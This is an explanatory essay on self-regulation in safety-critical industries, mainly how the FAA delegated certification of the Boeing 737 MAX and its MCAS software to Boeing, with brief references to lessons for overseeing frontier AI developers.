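# Self-regulation failures in aviation and other safety-critical industries, and their lessons for AI developers

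## What self-regulation is and why safety-critical industries use it

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, 189 in the first and 157 in the second, according to the University of Michigan Ford School. Boeing's own employees had done much of the work of approving the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that regulates civil aviation.

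Writers on artificial intelligence mostly cite the case as a warning. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield did so in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), arguing that governments should delegate regulatory duties to independent bodies and never to the regulated companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same lesson for the auditors of AI companies. In late September 2026 President Trump, sitting among AI executives, promised "tremendous self-regulation". Lina Khan, a former antitrust official, calls such self-regulation a clear mistake in *Slippery slop*. Yet some of the same executives hold up the FAA as a model. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for binding rules like those that agencies such as the FAA apply to aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Proposals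 for an FAA for AI need to account for the fact that aircraft makers do much of the FAA's work.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do much of the safety checking on those models themselves. Brundage and colleagues note that even when outsiders take part, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

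Self-regulation means that those who run a risky activity also set, check or enforce some or all of its safety rules. Few industries do all three themselves. The FAA writes the standards for new airliners and formally keeps the final decision on whether a design meets them, but Boeing's staff did a large share of the checking on the 737 MAX. The system that failed was therefore a mixed one. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a verdict on the aircraft as "a case study of the complete and total failure of self-regulation", which is too strong in one respect, because a public regulator had full legal powers over the whole process.

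### Forms of self-regulation

Five arrangements fit the definition, and they differ mainly in whom the checker works for.

The most ordinary form of self-regulation is in-house quality assurance. A company employs people to check that their colleagues designed and built a product as required, and keeps that work separate from making the product. For instance, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing added inspections at its fuselage supplier and created the post of senior vice president of quality (Fortune, 2024).

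Delegated certification goes a step further by giving a manufacturer's own employees the regulator's authority to find that a product meets the legal requirements. Aviation has relied on it for about a century, but hog inspection is a simpler example. The US Department of Agriculture adopted a rule that moves parts of that inspection from government workers to the slaughterhouse's employees, according to Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*.

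Sometimes the operator is a government agency that oversees its own operations. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so its staff judge the safety of tools that their own agency uses. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that members of the House transportation committee want the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the risks of one such tool.

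An agency may also promote the industry it regulates. Until Congress broke it up in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. Its staff did not work for the power companies, but the agency's success depended partly on the industry's growth.

Finally, an industry body can police its members. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear firms founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, recommends the institute as a model for AI companies.

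These arrangements often overlap. Boeing's quality inspectors check its aircraft, and so do Boeing employees who act for the FAA. In each case much depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers who appoint, pay, appraise and can overrule the person who checks safety. Clark and Hadfield describe how the reporting line changed for engineers who act for the FAA, although manufacturers have paid them throughout. These engineers used to report directly to the FAA, but under the later system a unit inside the company selects them and the company manages them.

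### Why governments accept it

The simplest reason for self-regulation is cost. Fortune (2024) reported that using manufacturers' employees saves the FAA money and, at least in theory, gives it the benefit of their expertise. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees to stop relying on manufacturers for certification tests, according to MPR News' *Not just airplanes*. The FAA was defending its own practice, so the estimate deserves some caution. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with 40,000 or more engineers at Boeing. Even if those figures are well off, the gap is too large for the FAA to duplicate Boeing's engineering staff. The FAA also can't easily hire Boeing's best engineers, because Boeing pays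 more.

Other agencies also rely on the companies they regulate. The Federal Railroad Administration lets railways certify their own conductors and engineers, and the Food and Drug Administration relies on drug companies to test new drugs, though its own scientists then review the data. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform thinks the public would be surprised at how common such arrangements are. He told the same reporters that the agencies lack the money and technical capacity to do more.

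A second justification is that firms lose money when their products fail, so their interests match the regulator's. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a sociologist's study of how the FAA approves aircraft, found that a series of official reviews used this reasoning to dismiss worries about conflicts of interest. Downer's example is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which got a bad reputation from a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, although the statistical case against it was doubtful. TWA took out full-page advertisements to say that it owned none. Airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, few bought its well-regarded successor, and the manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer adds that shipping is different because comprehensive insurance shields shipowners from the cost of disasters at sea.

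The DC-10 story shows that crashes can ruin a manufacturer, but not that the prospect of ruin governs every decision. As Downer himself points out, makers of large aircraft more or less stake the company's survival on each new design, and if self-interest were enough, there would be no need for certification. Brookings notes that Boeing was reportedly under pressure to win approval for the 737 MAX quickly and keep pace with Airbus. A late aircraft is certain to cost its maker money soon, while a crash may never happen.

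### Judging the builder instead of the machine

The third reason is that the maker knows the product best. Downer argues that the FAA would be badly placed to judge a modern aircraft even with unlimited money. He published this argument in a journal the following year as *Trust and technology* (2010).

His opening example is the bird-strike test. To certify a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine's most vulnerable point, so someone has to decide where that is, and it depends on the design of the fan blade and the mass and speed of the bird. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots, reasoning that a faster bird would stress the blade less. Critics want 250 knots, the legal maximum below 10,000 feet, and the Air Line Pilots Association has questioned whether anyone has proved the FAA's reasoning. Engineers, statisticians and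 ornithologists all help set this one parameter of one component's test, and they end up with a compromise.

Downer argues that certification rests on judgement, because an aircraft could meet every standard, pass every test and still be unsafe. Sound judgement requires tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by working closely with a system and cannot fully write down. The maker's engineers have this knowledge, but the regulator's staff do not. In 1989 an internal FAA review conceded that its staff were too unfamiliar with the Boeing 747-400's flight management system to contribute usefully to the test requirements. But the maker pays its engineers, so the public has little reason to take their word. The regulator's staff, who are independent, therefore vouch for them. They find out which engineers are competent, careful and honest, and accept the technical findings of those they trust. Downer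 calls this "second-order" regulation.

Regulators who talk with engineers every day hear which teams are respected and which are not, and they can understand this without being able to design an aircraft themselves. Downer quotes an oil-industry regulator who asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting him first. In 1998 the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, recommended that the FAA put its engineering effort into examining the competence and integrity of design organisations rather than looking for faults in particular designs.

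Downer thinks the dependence also explains why self-regulation goes further in aviation than in fields like restaurant hygiene. A health inspector cannot visit every restaurant, but she can inspect a sample herself to learn how far to trust the rest. The FAA often cannot do this, because checking even a sample of the engineering would take knowledge it lacks.

Downer's argument has held up only in part. If the regulator's job is to know the builders, its staff have to spend time with them. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government audit which found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing the agency's work, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. So little contact hardly counts as second-order regulation either. Downer may also have treated the gap in knowledge between regulator and manufacturer as more fixed than it is. No regulator will know as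 much as the manufacturer, but a smaller gap might have been enough in the case of the 737 MAX. According to Brookings, the task force that the FAA commissioned after the crashes concluded that the agency would probably have looked harder at the features that caused them if its staff had understood the technical details better.

Trusting insiders also means adopting their blind spots. Downer gives the example of crash survivability. Aviation engineers tend to define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, and outsiders who press for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats have struggled to be heard, though such measures might save people in the many accidents that are not immediately fatal. The approach also may not work as well in other industries. In a later paper, Downer argues that calculations of a new airliner's reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons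 peculiar to aviation, and that nuclear regulators should not expect the same success.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago developed the idea in the 1970s, arguing that powerful industries come over time to dominate the agencies set up to control them. Downer traces the idea's roots to work by Marver Bernstein in the 1950s. Capture can happen because a regulator depends on the industry for its knowledge, or because officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason not to offend it. Brookings gives the example of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, who had earlier left the agency to work for a trade association that argued Boeing's case before returning.

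Peter DeFazio, who led the congressional investigation of the 737 MAX, found that FAA officials were calling Boeing "a customer", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA’s ‘cozy’ relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*. In surveys from early 2020, FAA employees and managers said strong pressure from industry was affecting the agency's safety culture.

Such evidence suggests capture, but a close relationship between regulator and industry does not prove it. The concept assumes that the industry's interests can be distinguished from the public's, and in aviation both want safe aircraft. Dependence of the kind Downer describes would also produce a close relationship, even if the officials were honest. A clearer sign of capture is a decision in which officials favoured the company against the advice of their own technical staff. Brookings reports that FAA managers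 sided with Boeing over the FAA's own engineers on several issues during the 737 MAX programme.

### The case for delegation and the case against it

Peter Van Doren, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told MPR News that hardly anyone noticed delegation before 2019 because, with a few exceptions, it had worked. Accident data partly support him. The FAA was already delegating heavily between 1982 and 1991. Of the 120 major accidents in that period for which investigators identified a cause, they attributed 12.5 per cent to the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 per cent to human error, according to GAO figures that Downer cites. But the figures cannot show that delegation is responsible for the low share of design-related accidents, because aviation also has mandatory accident reporting, extensive flight testing and a large body of public research. "Human error" can also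 include a pilot's failure to cope with a bad design.

A Cato Institute commentary on the crashes makes an economic argument that is more ambivalent. It argues that a public body with enough engineers to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. Such a body would also demand more safety than the public would willingly pay for, because people would scrutinise it only after something had gone wrong. Delegation keeps regulation affordable by weakening it, but the public still believes that the government has checked the product, and companies escape the suspicion they would face in an openly unregulated market. This is an odd defence of delegation, and its point about public belief is close to Downer's view that the FAA encourages a misleading picture of certification as objective measurement.

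The Brookings analysis is more critical, though it accepts that delegation can bring important benefits and is unlikely to go away. It identifies conditions under which delegation tends to fail: the company has a reason to withhold information, the agency cannot monitor the work because it is complex and the agency has few staff, and the company has political influence over the agency. All of these conditions were present in the case of the 737 MAX. Congress had widened the FAA's power to delegate in 2018, a change Boeing used its political influence to support.

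So neither side wants the FAA to do all the checking itself. They disagree about whether the 737 MAX was a rare exception in a system that works or the kind of result to expect when those conditions coincide. Brookings has the stronger argument, because government auditors had reported for years before the first crash that the FAA was not adequately overseeing the people who did work on its behalf.

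## How the FAA hands certification work to Boeing

The FAA must certify every American-made airliner before anyone can sell or use it in the United States. The manufacturer must show that its design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does, through either its own staff or designees, who are company employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

The most detailed public account of this delegation on the 737 MAX is the final report of the House Transportation Committee, in which the committee's Democratic majority staff harshly criticize both Boeing and the FAA. Two senior Republicans on the committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, were milder. They said in a statement published by the trade journal AJOT that the FAA had followed its process as it then stood, and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluating. The two positions are closer than they sound, because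 much of the majority staff's criticism is of the process itself.

### From application to type certificate

In June 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to certify the first MAX model by amending the 737's 1967 type certificate, so it did not have to certify the whole aircraft again. Boeing also had commercial reasons to build on the old design. Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010, and a 2011 estimate put the cost of a new airliner at around $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737.

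After the application, the FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, which is the list of regulations that the aircraft must meet and the version of each. For the 737 MAX, Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation, the 737 NG, including 94 to the aircraft's systems. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a certification basis that mixed regulations as they stood in 1967, in 2012 and in between, with special conditions and exemptions. The JATR called setting the basis a negotiation between the applicant and the FAA, and found that they had not always documented what they agreed.

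Certification plans come next and set out how the manufacturer will show compliance for each part of the project. The MAX had 93 of them, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel the transportation secretary appointed to review the FAA's certification process. The FAA decides which items its own staff will handle, called retained items, and which to leave to Boeing's designees.

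Boeing then carries out the tests and analyses, including flight tests, simulator sessions and safety assessments of what would happen if a system failed. Either an FAA engineer or a designee examines the results and makes the finding of compliance. If a designee makes the finding, the FAA should review the work according to its risk before issuing the type certificate. The FAA issued the MAX's amended certificate in March 2017, a little under five years after Boeing applied. The Special Committee gives five to eight years as the usual range.

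A type certificate approves only the design. Quartz's *FAA reportedly plans to deregulate the plane certification process* explains that an airliner also needs a production certificate, which lets the manufacturer build copies of the design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. People often confuse the three, and the House staff in places call the March 2017 approval an airworthiness certificate.

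### The Organization Designation Authorization programme

The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme through a 2005 rule and had it in full use by 2009. The programme merged several older kinds of delegation, widened the range of tasks the FAA could delegate and made more companies eligible. It also moved the FAA towards supervising a company's whole system of designees. Boeing holds an ODA, and its designees belong to a unit inside the company.

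Delegation was meant to save the FAA's engineers for the work that most needed them. Designees would approve designs that were well understood, non-critical or low-risk, while the FAA stayed directly involved with safety-critical designs and anything "new and novel". The House Transportation Committee cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This does not prove that the FAA had abandoned the programme's purpose, because much of a new airliner is conventional engineering and a high share of the tasks could be routine.

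Deciding which tasks are routine is harder, because the FAA depends on the manufacturer for most of what it knows about the design. The Special Committee acknowledged that information Boeing provided early on played a key role in the FAA's decision to allow an amended certificate and its choice of what to oversee directly. The JATR could not establish how items were selected for the attention of the FAA's Boeing office. Other authorities publish guidelines for this selection, usually based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience with it.

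The most important item on the MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's engineers did not consider it novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) panel thought it should have counted as novel. Reserving novel designs for the regulator gives little protection if no one challenges the manufacturer's view of what is novel.

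### How the FAA's share shrank on the 737 MAX

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 (32 per cent) of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (87 per cent), and the FAA's own share had fallen from 59 to 12. The House staff took these counts from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

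Other reviews give slightly different figures for the share of plans initially delegated. The Special Committee counted 35 of 93, and the JATR put the share at about 40 per cent. They may have counted different things or used different dates. By any of these counts, the FAA kept most of the work at first.

According to the Special Committee, the FAA delegated more as it gained confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the items. This is reasonable in a long project, because regulators can examine a design closely while it is unsettled and hand over the remaining work once they understand it. But it works only if the design doesn't change significantly afterwards, and Boeing changed MCAS substantially during the programme. The JATR found that the FAA had at first retained safety-critical areas, including safety documents on MCAS, and later delegated them. It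 also observed that the FAA did not seem to commonly let a manufacturer's unit accept certification plans.

The JATR did not consider heavy delegation dangerous as long as the FAA stayed engaged and supervised the work properly. Its ability to do so depended on its staff. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 designees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. There were therefore 33 designees for each member of the FAA office and about 63 for each engineer. Only six of the engineers were senior, or one for every 250 designees. The inspector general counted slightly fewer FAA staff, 42 people including 23 engineers, which makes the ratios about 36 and 65.

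These ratios are crude because the JATR counted the staff in 2019, two years after the FAA had approved the MAX, and those staff also had to cover Boeing's other airliners. Even so, the JATR found only two technical staff assigned to each Boeing programme, and some were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness work.

The office's engineers both made the findings on retained items and supervised Boeing's designees, so every item the FAA kept left less time for supervision. A short-staffed office therefore has a reason to delegate more, regardless of an item's risk. The JATR seems to have had this in mind when it recommended that the office have enough experienced engineers to keep a shortage from limiting decisions to retain work. It said only that the shortage may have contributed to the small number of FAA specialists on the MAX.

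The staffing problem was already known. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee the programme, and that its oversight often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions criticised a planned reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They warned that audits done months or years later were unlikely to find an unsafe design. Unions have an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but the inspector general broadly agreed with them on this point. A later audit by the inspector general concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes hindered its oversight of the MAX.

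### The Changed Product Rule and the crew-alerting exception

The FAA keeps amending its design regulations to improve safety, and a completely new aircraft has to meet the latest versions. Under the Changed Product Rule, when a manufacturer alters an approved design, the changed parts and any parts affected by the changes must meet the latest regulations, but the rest can stay as it was. A manufacturer can ask for an exception if meeting the latest version would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

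In July 2012 the FAA decided that the 737 MAX was a "significant product level change", so Boeing had to meet the 2012 regulations in the affected areas or obtain exceptions. It obtained about 40 exceptions.

This exception concerned how the plane alerts pilots to faults. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS), or the Airbus equivalent, which displays faults in the cockpit and helps pilots decide which to deal with first when several occur together. The 737 did not have one. In June 2012, about two weeks before the formal application, a Boeing employee gave a presentation on the risk that the regulators would require one. Many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, so the latest regulation applied to them, and the 737's existing alerting system would not comply.

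The presentation estimated that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk". It would also significantly affect pilot training, which mattered because airlines wanted pilots to move easily between the old 737 and the new one. Boeing planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety, and to do this it had to convince the FAA that the gain was "not overwhelming". The presentation called for help from Boeing's finance staff in structuring the "cost story", and for "buy-in" from Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees whose job was to represent the FAA.

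Boeing was entitled to argue cost, because the rule allows exceptions for impracticality. Its search for "buy-in" is more troubling, because Boeing was trying to win over the people who were meant to judge compliance for the FAA before it went to the FAA itself.

In February 2014 the FAA noted that it might disagree with Boeing's reasoning, much of which was about keeping the cockpit similar to that of earlier 737s. It eventually accepted the argument, and the MAX largely kept the older alerts. Boeing did not have to meet the requirements that alerts reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, or that the system prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. The aircraft did comply with other parts of the same regulation, but the JATR found that readers of the certificate's data sheet needed considerable background knowledge to work out which ones.

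It is uncertain whether an EICAS would have saved either aircraft. The House staff say only that some experts believe it might have eased the pilots' confusion. The JATR found a clearer weakness in Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737 and would therefore be confused by differences between the two models. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots, including the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, went straight to it.

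### Why the combined effect of the changes went unassessed

The JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes. But the process did not adequately address how changes added up, how new systems worked with old ones, or how pilots would cope with the result. Boeing submitted separate evidence that each change met the relevant regulation, and it did most of its risk analysis on individual changes or subsystems.

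The review left out the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, because Boeing had not altered them and none of the changes affected them. But MCAS used their readings, and preliminary evidence suggested that the interaction between MCAS and the sensors contributed to both crashes. The rule covered what the new software might do to the rest of the aircraft, but not how an unchanged part might affect the software. The JATR recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

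It also found that the guidance on when a changed aircraft needs a new type certificate focused on large structural changes. Neither new software nor a new role for the pilots counted as a substantial change. The guidance had no criteria for deciding when a design was too old to take advantage of newer safety rules, and a manufacturer could keep amending an aircraft's certificate indefinitely. The 737's basic electronic architecture had remained largely the same for 50 years.

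### Whether a new type certificate would have helped

The Special Committee, by contrast, reported that experts consistently said a new type certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft than the amended one. It had put the question to nearly everyone it interviewed. A new certificate would have meant certifying the entire aircraft again, including parts airlines already used on the previous 737. The committee still recommended more attention to how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft and to the effect of many changes over time.

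A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called the conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a June 2020 letter to the Senate commerce committee. He argued that the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid many safety regulations introduced since 1967, including those on crew alerting, and that it had severely limited evaluation of how pilots would interact with the aircraft's systems.

The Special Committee's evidence is weaker than its unanimity suggests. It reported opinions, and the people it spoke to included staff from the FAA's Boeing office and a large group of Boeing engineers, test pilots and safety specialists. It called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory". The engineer alleged wrongdoing by his own employer, and the House staff quote his letter without independently testing all of its claims.

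Still, the engineer has the better argument about standards. A new certificate would have required the latest rules throughout, and Boeing said in its own presentation that the existing alerts fell short of them. The result would have been no safer only if modern crew alerting adds nothing to safety. The Special Committee is more persuasive about scrutiny. MCAS was new to the 737, so the amended certificate already covered it, and the FAA still delegated the safety documents. With the same staff and the same trust in Boeing, the FAA might have delegated them under a new certificate too.

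### The defence from the safety record

Defenders of the FAA's system point to its results. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death on 10.5 to 11 million flights a year. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, repeated the figure to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second crash. The Special Committee made a similar case over a longer period, citing a fall in the fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. Starting in 1996 exaggerates the trend, because TWA flight 800 and ValuJet flight 592 both crashed that year, but no one disputes that flying became much safer.

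The House Transportation Committee staff replied that this success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, fostering overconfidence in certification and a habit of equating compliance with safety. Complacency is hard to prove from the outside, but the JATR offers some support for this view. Some of the Boeing engineers it met emphasised meeting individual requirements without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them.

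A better objection is that the safety record of American airlines is weak evidence about the ODA programme. It excludes both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Most of the airliners in service during those years also had designs that the FAA approved before the programme was in full use.

The House staff name two aircraft that Boeing developed under the ODA programme, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and regulators grounded both. The 787 was grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents, in which no one died. Investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. The records of these two aircraft are more relevant to the programme than millions of safe flights on older designs, though two is a small sample and the staff accept that delegation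 did not cause every problem with either aircraft.

### The 2018 law and the 2026 proposal

Congress passed the FAA Reauthorization Act in October 2018, the month of the first crash. Besides widening delegation, the law required the FAA to set up an office to improve the ODA programme and make delegation decisions more consistent. The FAA opened it in March 2019, when the second crash occurred. The law also required an expert panel to review existing ODAs and recommend better oversight. Its members included safety experts and the FAA's unions, but also manufacturers and the ODA holders themselves. Congress wanted these measures to make delegation work more smoothly, and wrote them before investigators had reported their findings on the MAX.

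The FAA's latest proposal, published on 26 June 2026 and open for comment until 25 August, would change the regulations that go into the certification basis, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. Manufacturers often need an exemption, a special condition or a finding of equivalent safety when a regulation does not fit their design. The FAA wants to write the ones it issues most often into the regulations. It says this would save manufacturers and the agency time and money while maintaining or improving safety. Many of the changes concern cabins, emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and engine controls, and several would bring American rules closer to European ones.

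The proposal could help with one of the JATR's complaints, since a published rule is easier to follow than a series of negotiated agreements. But each special case requires the manufacturer to supply more data and the FAA to do more analysis. Removing that step makes sense for a medical stretcher or a lavatory, where the FAA has seen the same request many times. It would be riskier for flight controls, where a request may be the FAA engineers' first sign that a design contains something unfamiliar. AVweb's account mentions no change to delegation or to the Changed Product Rule.

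## How the FAA missed the danger in the 737 MAX flight-control software

MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing engineers raised parts of this problem in 2012, 2015 and 2016. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, and Insurance Journal (2020) reported that some of them had never before seen a full account of how it worked.

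### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 sits close to the ground because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when more passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews usually lifted luggage by hand. On the previous 737, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this meant that adding thrust at a high angle of attack pitched the nose up further and could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the aircraft drops.

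The new engines also caused trouble in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre at high speed and a high angle of attack. The FAA expects pilots to feel smooth resistance as they pull back on the control column, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

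In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the conditions for the delivered version to activate: the autopilot had to be off, the flaps retracted and the angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed. It does not list a g-force condition, though one would have kept MCAS inactive in an ordinary climb, even with a false angle-of-attack reading.

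The MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker was safer because it used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. It had limited power to lower the nose, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### How one sensor brought down two aircraft

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

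On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but they didn't fully counter the last few.

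A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain noticed the repeated nose-down movements and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand until they landed.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. After two MCAS activations, the crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged brief electric trim inputs, which suggest the crew had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the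 aircraft pitched down.

In its August 2020 review of the aircraft, the FAA listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

### How the hazard class decided the safeguards

When a manufacturer assesses a system, it assigns each possible failure a hazard class of minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on how bad the result would be. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if the software moved the stabilizer as far as it could. According to the NTSB, a major failure had a remote probability and could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. Boeing's engineers classed an unintended activation during the wind-up turn as hazardous, the next class up.

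An example shows how much the class matters. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours, and the limits in the table apply. Neither the failure rate nor the limits come from Boeing's analysis.

| Hazard class | Illustrative limit per flight hour | One sensor, failing once in 100,000 hours | Two independent sensors that must agree, both failing once in 10 billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
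| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Just meets the limit | Meets the limit |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 100 times too often | Meets the limit |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times too often | Meets the limit by a factor of 10 |

The last column comes from multiplying 1 in 100,000 by itself, which is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. A shared cause, such as a flock of birds or a repeated maintenance error, would break that assumption. If one sensor failure in 1,000 had a cause that disabled both, the pair would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the catastrophic limit. The calculation also assumes that no one flies for long with one sensor already broken, but the Lion Air aircraft made two flights with the same fault.

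Angle-of-attack sensors were known to be vulnerable. The House staff cite a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging the sensors on American aircraft. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Neither count gives a failure rate, because neither includes the total hours flown.

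The test covers single failures as well as probability. FAA guidance quoted by the House staff says that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. That guidance covers a different category of aeroplane, but in its guidance for airliners, the FAA also expects manufacturers to identify significant single failures. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, it would have struggled to justify using one sensor, however reliable.

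### The assumption about pilots

Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabilizer and follow the standard procedure within four seconds. A runaway stabilizer is a familiar fault in which the motor moves the stabilizer without a command.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it never simulated the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the column getting heavier. Unlike the accident crews, they did not also have to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. After the March 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots repeat the assessment and kept the same hazard class.

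Boeing used the same assumptions about pilot responses on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. But the House staff note that the JATR found no studies to support the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a fault. The three crews who faced a false MCAS activation responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. After the crashes, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke of a gap between those assumptions and what the crews had experienced.

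Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, even as the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

In May 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS to outsiders. According to an entry in a company database, "every new buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and the airlines, through changes to manuals and training. One of the programme's main goals was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. An employee who summarised the meeting in June warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to keep using the name inside Boeing, but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim,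 an existing function that also moves the stabilizer. They agreed to check the plan with one of Boeing's authorized representatives, who approved it.

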